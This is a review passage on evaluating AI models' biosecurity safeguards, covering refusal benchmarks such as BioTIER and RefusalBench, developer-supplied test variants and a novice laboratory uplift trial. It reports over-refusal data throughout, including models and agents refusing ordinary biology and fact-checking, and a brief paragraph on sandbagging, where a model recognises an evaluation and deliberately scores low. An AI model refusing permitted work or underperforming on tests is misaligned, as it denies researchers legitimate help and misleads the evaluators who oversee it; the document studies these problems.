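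In its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes running capability tests at the highest reasoning effort, to find an upper limit, and safety tests at the lowest, because most people use the models that way. Both choices are reasonable, but combining the results is risky because a refusal rate measured at low effort may not apply when the same model reasons at length, which is when it is most capable.

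By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable is on general sale and has safeguards that prevent some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

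Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to assess the risk of both configurations. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Like OpenAI, it therefore judged the model's ability by testing a less restricted version than the one most customers use.

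However, Mythos is a customer product and keeps some of its safeguards. If it refuses questions in a test, the refusals will still affect its score, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI's safeguards-removed variant avoids that problem but is available only to people OpenAI chooses. A vetted laboratory could at least apply for access to Mythos, although Anthropic's programme is for useful research, not outside evaluation.

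According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the safeguards on Fable 5 stopped a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Evaluators therefore have to record which model answered each question. If the 40 blocked questions in the example of 100 went to a weaker model that got 20 of them right, the total score would be 56%, which describes neither model. Counting those 40 as refusals would be wrong when measuring the help delivered, because the customer did receive answers.

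Companies also change their filters after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after the launch, because they had stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Scores on a general biology test that counted blocks as errors could have risen suddenly that month without any change in what the model knew, while scores on a virology test might have risen very little.

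The same effect can make models appear to get worse. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several of its biology tests. Some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. SecureBio finds that the long-term trend is still clearly upwards, but a reader comparing one generation with the next could easily mistake stricter safeguards for a loss of knowledge.

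Refusal rates can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it could apply a more cautious refusal boundary to users the company had flagged as potentially high risk. A refusal rate measured from an ordinary account may therefore be too low for flagged users, and an evaluator whose questions triggered a flag would probably measure a rate too high for everyone else.

Even with its safeguards removed, a model might score misleadingly low because it recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and is therefore somewhat worried about its biology results. SecureBio's findings contain no direct evidence of sandbagging, but a refusal-corrected score would not reveal it, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong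 answer.

### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Wang and colleagues needed no special permission to test models that were already on sale, but they could not see how those models would have handled the tasks that filters blocked. SecureBio could, because OpenAI cooperated. Outside evaluators of closed models generally have to choose between independence and this kind of access.

SecureBio's assessments show how access affects what testers can learn. It had eight days of access to two GPT-5.5 checkpoints that had their filters off but still refused many requests. On the protein-design tasks, refusals left too few complete attempts to support firm conclusions. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model, but it refused so often that they struggled to gauge its knowledge of virology. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a variant with safeguards removed. The specialists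 used it for their manual tests, so they no longer had to guess what knowledge refusals were hiding in those conversations. The launch version had still refused the highest-level planning steps in protein design.

In its published principles for model assessment, SecureBio commits to requesting both a version without safety filters or safety training and one as close as possible to the planned product. The principles are guidance on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and they treat refusals as an obstacle to measurement, as does the European code of practice. SecureBio can only request these versions, but if it considers its access insufficient, it commits to saying so in its public report.

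SecureBio also chooses its own methods, discloses whether a developer has paid for the work, and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. These rules make it harder for a developer to suppress a bad result, but they do not help if the developer withholds the version that would have produced it or supplies that version too late for thorough testing.

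SecureBio also has to trust the developer's description of a test version. If OpenAI had damaged a model's abilities while removing its refusal training, the safeguards-removed variant's scores would understate what the original could do. The similar VCT scores across four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest little loss of knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about tasks with many steps, where small weaknesses can add up.

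The released model may also differ from the test versions. The GPT-5.5 test version scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology in April. Two months later, SecureBio reported 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and put that about nine points above GPT-5.5. This implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, about six points higher than in April. SecureBio does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or SecureBio may have run it with different software or settings.

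OpenAI's response to the missing refusals is good evidence that this kind of cooperation can work. It supplied the version that exposed the problem, learned of the result within four days of granting access, and provided a corrected version a week later. It had a strong interest in cooperating because it could fix the problem before the launch and the publication of the findings. A developer that expected a damaging result and had no time to correct it would have much less reason to supply such a version.

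## BioTIER and other tests that score refusal itself

After OpenAI's repair, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on one dangerous task. A model that declined every question about biology would do the same, so the result is no evidence that Astra can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Measuring that ability requires both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer. BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio published in July 2026, contains both.

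### Three tiers of access

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand. A prompt entered the test only after three rounds of expert review and agreement among the reviewers. Each prompt belongs to one of three tiers, each with a recommendation about who should get an answer.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the highest risk, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
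| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the Catastrophe Avoidance material from training data, which would reduce a model's knowledge as well as its tendency to share it.

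The scoring treats the user as an unverified member of the public, so a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the first two tiers and answer the other 144. Combining the two hazardous tiers into one score loses some information. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 63%, the same as a far more dangerous model that refused 63% of each tier.

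Some of the dual-use material covers everyday work for a virologist, such as measuring how much virus a sample contains. If a model refuses to explain this to a virologist with an ordinary account, BioTIER counts the refusal as correct.

### How BioTIER judges a refusal

The evaluator sends each prompt on its own, with no tools or follow-up questions, and uses the model's highest publicly available reasoning setting if it has one. If a filter stops the exchange, the result counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, classify the reply by vote.

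The graders count a reply as an answer if it contains the specific information the prompt requested, even if the reply is incomplete or full of warnings, and as a refusal if it offers only generic or related information. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and averaged the results.

The scoring does not check whether an answer is correct or useful, so a confident mistake counts the same as an expert protocol. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the result as a measure of refusal policy and an upper bound on access to information. The bound applies only to single, direct requests, because the test leaves out long conversations and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

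Under BioTIER's rules, a model that knows only generalities can appear to refuse, because its replies will be generic. This is the reverse of the problem with knowledge tests, where a refusal can look like ignorance. Ignorance probably had little effect on BioTIER's highest refusal scores, which went to very capable models. It could matter more for a model that had lost its biological knowledge through filtering or unlearning.

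### Results for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Results on the benign prompts varied much less, and most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of correct refusal, but it also answered the smallest share of benign prompts, 76.3%.

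SecureBio concludes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, its plain-language summary of the study, that a model can become safer without over-refusing. That seems right for models in the middle of the range, several of which refused most of the hazardous prompts and still answered nearly all the benign ones. But the eight models that refused more than 90% of the hazardous prompts, all of them Anthropic's, each answered fewer than 90% of the benign ones.

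Frequent refusal also doesn't guarantee safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on prompts outside biology, many of them about hateful or offensive content. It found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one test and still gave unsafe replies to 12% of the harmful ones.

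An overall score of about 95% can also hide a specific weakness. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models failed to refuse. Models from other developers had the same weakness.

### Over-refusal near the boundary

Of the 144 benign prompts, 60 concern subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as how pathogens evolve or the history of biological weapons programmes. The other 84 cover ordinary biology. The table shows how many prompts the two models with the most over-refusal declined in at least seven of ten runs.

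| Model | Refused near the boundary (of 60) | Refused in ordinary biology (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

Filters make this pattern likely because they block any exchange whose estimated danger is above a set threshold. A question about how kidneys work gets a low estimate, so it passes at any sensible threshold. A question about how governments enforce the ban on biological weapons shares vocabulary with a request for help making one, so its estimate may be as high as that of some dangerous prompts. If the developer lowers the threshold to catch more dangerous prompts, the filter will block many questions like this before it blocks any about kidneys.

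Marshall and colleagues compared which prompts each model refused and found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Many of BioTIER's boundary prompts are conceptual questions about dangerous subjects, so a safeguard triggered by the subject will block them, while one based on how usable the answer would be should let them through.

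SecureBio describes these refusals as errors in judging borderline risks rather than blanket refusals. The counts only partly support this, because between a quarter and a third of the over-refused prompts concerned ordinary biology, including protein engineering and structural biology, where most other models refused almost nothing.

### Scores that change after release

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models, five to seven weeks after the first runs. The refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose by 28 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 and 12 points for two models from other companies, and stayed at 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. The share of benign prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two points.

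The kind of refusal also changed. In May, all of Gemini's refusals were responses generated by the model. By July, almost all of them were system-level blocks, so Google had evidently added a filter or made an existing one stricter. The model itself may not have changed.

SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly and publishes the results in an online tracker. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts. A week later, it answered 56.7%, about 28 more prompts, while its refusal of hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Another company's model's refusal of hazardous prompts had fallen from 88.5% to about 80% since early October. SecureBio traced both changes to system-level blocks. It notes that the change in Opus 5.5 fits Anthropic's 9 November statement that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers.

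The Opus 5.5 result suggests that the earlier, broader blocking added very little protection. Anthropic stopped refusing about 28 benign prompts, with almost no loss of protection as measured by BioTIER. Even after the change, Opus 5.5 refused over 40% of the benign prompts, far more than any of the 52 models in the original study.

Developers usually publish refusal rates when they launch a model. Each rate applies to the model and filter as they were on the day of the test, and the developer can later change the filter without renaming the model. Months after launch, the actual rate may be higher or lower than the published figure that a customer or regulator relies on. Rankings are also affected by test dates. Marshall and colleagues' first runs took place over 11 weeks, so a gap of a few points between two models may reflect only when each was tested. Knowledge scores from a variant without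 safeguards should stay accurate for longer, because changing a filter does not change what the model learned.

### RefusalBench: one task, three targets

BioTIER's benign prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model could tell some of them apart by style. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) avoided this by writing 141 prompts in 47 matched sets of three. Each set describes the same protein-design task for three targets. The benign target is an ordinary human protein, the borderline target comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use target is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, the team ran each prompt five times on 19 models.

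On average, the models refused 20.0% of the benign prompts, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones. Individual models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% over all 141 prompts. To measure how well a model distinguishes between the tiers, Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A model that refuses only the dual-use prompts, and all of them, scores 1. These are the results for five of the seven models that refused most often:

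| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in the study and refused prompts about a human protein almost as often as prompts about a toxin. Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, with no gain on dual-use prompts, which Opus 4.6 already refused every time. BioTIER shows a smaller change of the same kind. Opus 4.7 refused about one percentage point more of the benchmark's hazardous prompts than Opus 4.6 and answered at least seven points fewer of its benign ones.

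Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and 21% of those in BioTIER. One reason for the gap is that RefusalBench contains only protein-design tasks, while BioTIER's benign prompts cover most of biology. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the benign prompts used to measure it.

J also depends on which prompts a model is expected to refuse, and the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench have a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues therefore tested the models on 15 more prompts that asked for plainly harmful help. One model refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the plainly harmful ones. Its J rises from 0.13 with the dual-use prompts to 0.92 with the harmful ones, so a model that looks careless by the first measure is among the best in the study by the second.

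### Wording or hazard

Weidener and colleagues found that refusals to work on harmless human proteins varied widely between companies and between tasks. Anthropic's four models refused 44% of the benign prompts, compared with 13% for the other models. The Anthropic models refused 10% of the prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. The danger of the targets cannot explain these refusals. Weidener and colleagues think the safeguards respond more to how directly someone could apply the result than to biological keywords. But they did not try rewording the prompts, and they accept that a keyword explanation "cannot be fully excluded".

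The rise in refusals from benign to dual-use targets is ambiguous in the same way. Only the target changes, but its name and description change with it. In the paper's dual-use example, the target is described as a toxin and a "select agent", the US legal term for a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. A filter could react to these words without assessing what the work might lead to.

A better test would distinguish dangerous tasks from those that merely contain alarming words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with 107 tasks for AI agents. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain words such as "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional and look like ordinary laboratory work, and an agent can recognise the hazard only by analysing the accompanying biological data.

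The team tested 16 model-harness combinations three times on each task. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine work more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from system-level filters, which act before the model has analysed any data. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

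Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusal follows the surface text of a request, partly because the two refusal rates have a correlation of 0.91. That alone is weak evidence, because a company with a strict filter will block more biology of every kind, whatever triggers the filter. The higher refusal of routine tasks is more convincing, since a system that detected the hazards would show the opposite pattern. The difference also grew as the work's biosafety level rose from 1 to 3 on the four-level scale that laboratories use for containment.

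The task writers partly built this result into the test, however, by deliberately keeping obvious warning terms out of the hazardous tasks, while many of the routine tasks contained them. The experiment shows that filters miss hazards that the wording of a task does not reveal, but not how often dangerous requests in real life are worded that way. When the hazard was visible in the text, BioTIER's strictest models refused over 90% of prompts.

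RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal also differ in what counts as over-refusal. One routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom development. The dual-use example in RefusalBench is a similar task with a bacterial toxin. A refusal counts against a model on the first task but improves its J on the second. Wintermute and colleagues, however, describe their routine tasks as a measure of strictness, because even an ideal agent might refuse some of them.

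### Models that assess the risk themselves

If filters react to wording, letting the model examine the data might work better. Wintermute and colleagues tried this by asking agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when asked to perform them. Filters stopped so many attempts that the team calls these figures preliminary.

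The gain came with more false alarms. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, but declined only 4% when given them as ordinary requests. The judging instructions said that a task might raise a biosecurity concern, which may have made the model more likely to reject any task. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judging method, because a rejection counted as correct only if the model also named a matching risk. Even so, these numbers do not yet show that reasoning separates safe work from dangerous work better than filters do.

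LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, reports a more encouraging result in the later *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*: nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the purpose of a task. According to LatchBio, these safeguards helped the model detect malicious intent and did not lower its results on the company's other biology benchmarks.

### The cost to researchers

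A refusal in a chat wastes a minute. In an automated project with many steps, it can stop the whole job. If a model refuses each step with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps is

P(complete) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each of a project's 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of being refused, only 36% of projects would finish. But real refusals cluster by subject, so one laboratory may never notice them while another cannot use the model at all.

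Evidence that refusals hinder research in practice comes mostly from interviews and complaints. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on expert interviews suggesting that model safeguards often restrict beneficial work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, the other company behind BioSecBench-Refusal, on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle co-authored the benchmark and wants models that do more of this work. Neither source estimates how much research the refusals delay or prevent.

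### The case for strictness

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told *The New York Times* that a chatbot he tested gave him dangerous information he had not asked for. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the company behind the chatbot then added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. This is one person's account, but Relman could judge the content of the answers, which refusal tests do not try to do.

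The main argument for strictness is that the two kinds of error have very different costs. Suppose *p* is the chance that the person asking would misuse an answer, *H* is the harm that would follow, and *B* is the benefit of the answer to an honest user. Refusing is the better policy when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If the harm from a misused answer is a million times the benefit of a legitimate one, a developer should refuse even if only slightly more than one request in a million comes from someone who would misuse the answer. Nobody knows these quantities well, but a pandemic could be bad enough to justify refusing a great many honest scientists.

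The argument is weaker if refusal prevents little of the harm, because *H* should include only the harm that refusal prevents. SecureBio itself says that even the most robust safeguards offer "little practical security" if equally capable and more permissive models are freely available. Wintermute and colleagues add that refusal is one layer among several, alongside DNA-order screening, institutional oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. The argument also gives little support to refusing questions about the history of weapons programmes, because a good answer could hardly help anyone do harm. A developer may accept such refusals as a side effect of catching dangerous prompts, but the November change to Opus 5.5 suggests that many were avoidable.

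Anthropic also defends the breadth of Claude Fable 5's biology filter on grounds of timing. Its protections for Claude Opus 4 were "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks (Anthropic, 2025). For Fable 5, the company began with a very broad filter, which blocked almost all biology queries at launch, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the alternative was to delay the release until the filter was more precise. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, because a weaker model answered the blocked questions. Biologists therefore lost little that they had before, and everyone else got the new model sooner.

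### Access for verified researchers

Whether an answer does more harm than good depends on who is asking, and the prompt usually doesn't show that. Developers have therefore begun to relax safeguards for customers they have vetted. Anthropic planned such exemptions for the classifiers it introduced in May 2025.

In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weapons. This is close to BioTIER's recommendation for its two hazardous tiers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a separate programme that offers the specialised model GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and government partners who work on pandemic preparedness.

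The checks mostly concern organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The applicant must also have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a similar three-tier system. Research institutions would vouch for their members, and developers would monitor verified users, since an initial check cannot reveal later misuse.

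Marshall and colleagues support verified access but point out that people can share credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and verifying a person's identity does not establish their intent. Even close monitoring may not reveal intent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users who had hidden the purpose of their work, but did not know whether they meant any harm.

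Verification can also exclude honest scientists. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user objects that ordinary academics outside the major research centres, including in Brazil, receive blanket refusals while selected institutions get access. OpenAI's conditions give this complaint some support, because a small university laboratory may have nobody in charge of insider threats to name on the form, whereas a pharmaceutical company probably does.

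## A laboratory trial and the gap between test scores and real-world help

Neither question sets nor refusal tests measure uplift, which is how much a model's help changes what people can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Novices who could use the leading models of the time were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who had only the internet.

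### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main methods. Over eight weeks, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

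*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a common objection from critics that knowledge tests measure only how well a model repeats information anyone could have found with Google. The trial addresses this objection by comparing model users with an internet-only group. Both groups could search the web, so a model gave its users an advantage only if it helped them beyond what web search could.

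Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks because together they resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself, so the trial was also a proxy for work with dangerous pathogens.

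Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no laboratory instructions. Participants had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help.

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not switch to a more favorable one afterwards. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. After the trial, the team lowered the threshold for success in virus production because participants had received too little DNA to meet the original one, but it did so before anyone had seen results by group.

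### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The table combines the completion rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the ratios in the full paper. A ratio above 1 indicates better results for the group with models.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
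|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so each result is compatible with no effect. Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. The group with models also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. Hong and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.025).

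That result is weaker than it looks. The team used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and give P-values about half as large as the usual two-sided tests. It also tested several tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a positive result by chance more likely. The difference in speed gives some support to a real effect on cell culture, but it comes from the same people and the same task.

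Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into smaller steps, such as requesting the correct materials. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the group with language models. The steps within a task are cumulative, so these 21 results are not independent. If ten more people in one group start a task, that group stays ahead at later steps until enough of them drop out. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people progress. This is decent evidence that language models helped novices get started and keep going, though not that they helped them finish.

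### The effect of low completion rates

When planning the trial, the team expected 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculated their trial's power afterwards using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The internet-only group's 6.6% success rate corresponds to odds of about 0.07. Doubling those odds would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. Tripling them would have raised it to about 17%, with a 73% chance of detection.

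Small benefits on each task could add up to an effect of this size. The chance of completing all three core tasks is

P(all three) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where each *p* is the chance of completing one task for someone who has completed the ones before it. If a model raised each of these chances by a quarter, the overall chance would nearly double, because 1.25³ is about 1.95. A trial of this size would probably have missed it.

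The team combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They planned this analysis after the fact, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. The upper end of the range is the most useful part, because it makes a very large effect unlikely.

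METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. They had good reason to lower the success rates they expected, because the forecast of 27% implied about 21 successes in the group with models and there were four. But the experts had also predicted that models would make success a little over twice as likely, and the trial's interval still includes a ratio of that size.

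### Refusals during the trial

The models in the trial had their safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the developers had also removed refusal training, or how often a model declined a request.

If models refused often, the trial underestimates how much a version without refusal training could help. But refusals are unlikely to explain much of the null result, because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials, and participants who were refused could try another company's model. Rodriguez and colleagues, who reviewed the transcripts for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, attribute part of the failure to wrong advice.

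Someone using a public product to work on a real weapon would also face filters and would ask about subjects that models are trained to refuse. The trial therefore comes closer to measuring how much the models could help a novice than how much help companies were delivering. Since even the help they could give was modest, the safeguards of mid-2025 may have had less to prevent, at least among complete beginners, than one would expect from the question scores.

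### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

The trial's models included o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues chose the three companies' models partly because they did well on that test. Yet these models, which beat experts on questions about failed experiments, gave beginners little measurable help in the lab. The trial's low statistical power may hide some of the benefit, but a model with an expert's judgement might have been expected to produce an effect large enough for the trial to detect.

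One explanation is that the lab work depended on hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping them, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

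The pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the visual assessment of cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, and it was the core task with the clearest signs that models helped. More than 80% of people in both groups failed at DNA assembly, which begins with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer.

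Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined that first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original paper counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, but many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. The laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

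This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. The success rate at the bench would have been 21% if 56 people had started with a workable plan, but only 29 did, so it was 41%. The other 31 might not have done as well with a correct plan, since people who choose the right materials may also be more careful at the bench. Still, much of the failure came before any test of manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. But the internet-only group, which had no models to mislead it, did about as well at requesting correct materials and completing the task, so bad advice probably deprived participants of a possible advantage rather than leaving them worse off. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

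Mistakes like these also help explain why o3 scored so well on VCT but helped less than expected in the laboratory. An expert can often recognise a bad answer and ask again, but a beginner may spend days following it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well takes more expertise than their course provided. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet 40% never uploaded an image, even though pictures of cells were an obvious thing to ask about. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The evidence is thin, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking.

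For comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on written questions, including VCT. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they often did worse than the models working alone, so they were not getting the full benefit of the models. According to Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, refusals did not appear to make a meaningful difference.

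Models helped novices a great deal on written tests, but the trial could detect little benefit in the laboratory. A likely reason is that a specialist has already formulated each benchmark question, so a novice can pass all of it to the model, while in the laboratory the novice has to work out what to ask. VCT scores are therefore probably a better guide to how much a model would help a trained virologist than to how much it would help a beginner.

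The same reasoning suggests that the questions themselves are flawed, because they are tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) says that benchmarks built on figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. It introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. This should measure a model's judgement more realistically, though the test still doesn't involve a user.

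### Where the trial leaves the risk

The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials themselves. They practised the stages separately and never had to join them into one project. Other things were harder. Participants had only 156 hours, while a determined person could spend a year on the problem, and they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice.

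Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The cell culture result partly supports them, because 55% of novices learned that skill from the internet within eight weeks. Foundational skills may each be learnable, but only 6.6% of novices completed all three core tasks in that time, which better supports the opposing view that inexperience is a barrier.

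VCT scores have kept rising since the trial, and the 2026 models avoid some of the errors that misled participants. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. Higher scores and better advice on one step make that plausible, but it would take another trial to measure how much more novices would achieve.

Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, devotes his 2026 review to the gap between scores and risk. It covers research on benchmarks, trials with people, DNA-order screening and removing knowledge from models. SecureBio calls the connection between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*.

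Turner asked a team of AI agents to check the facts in his draft, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject. He finished the checking by hand.

### Scores as evidence for release decisions

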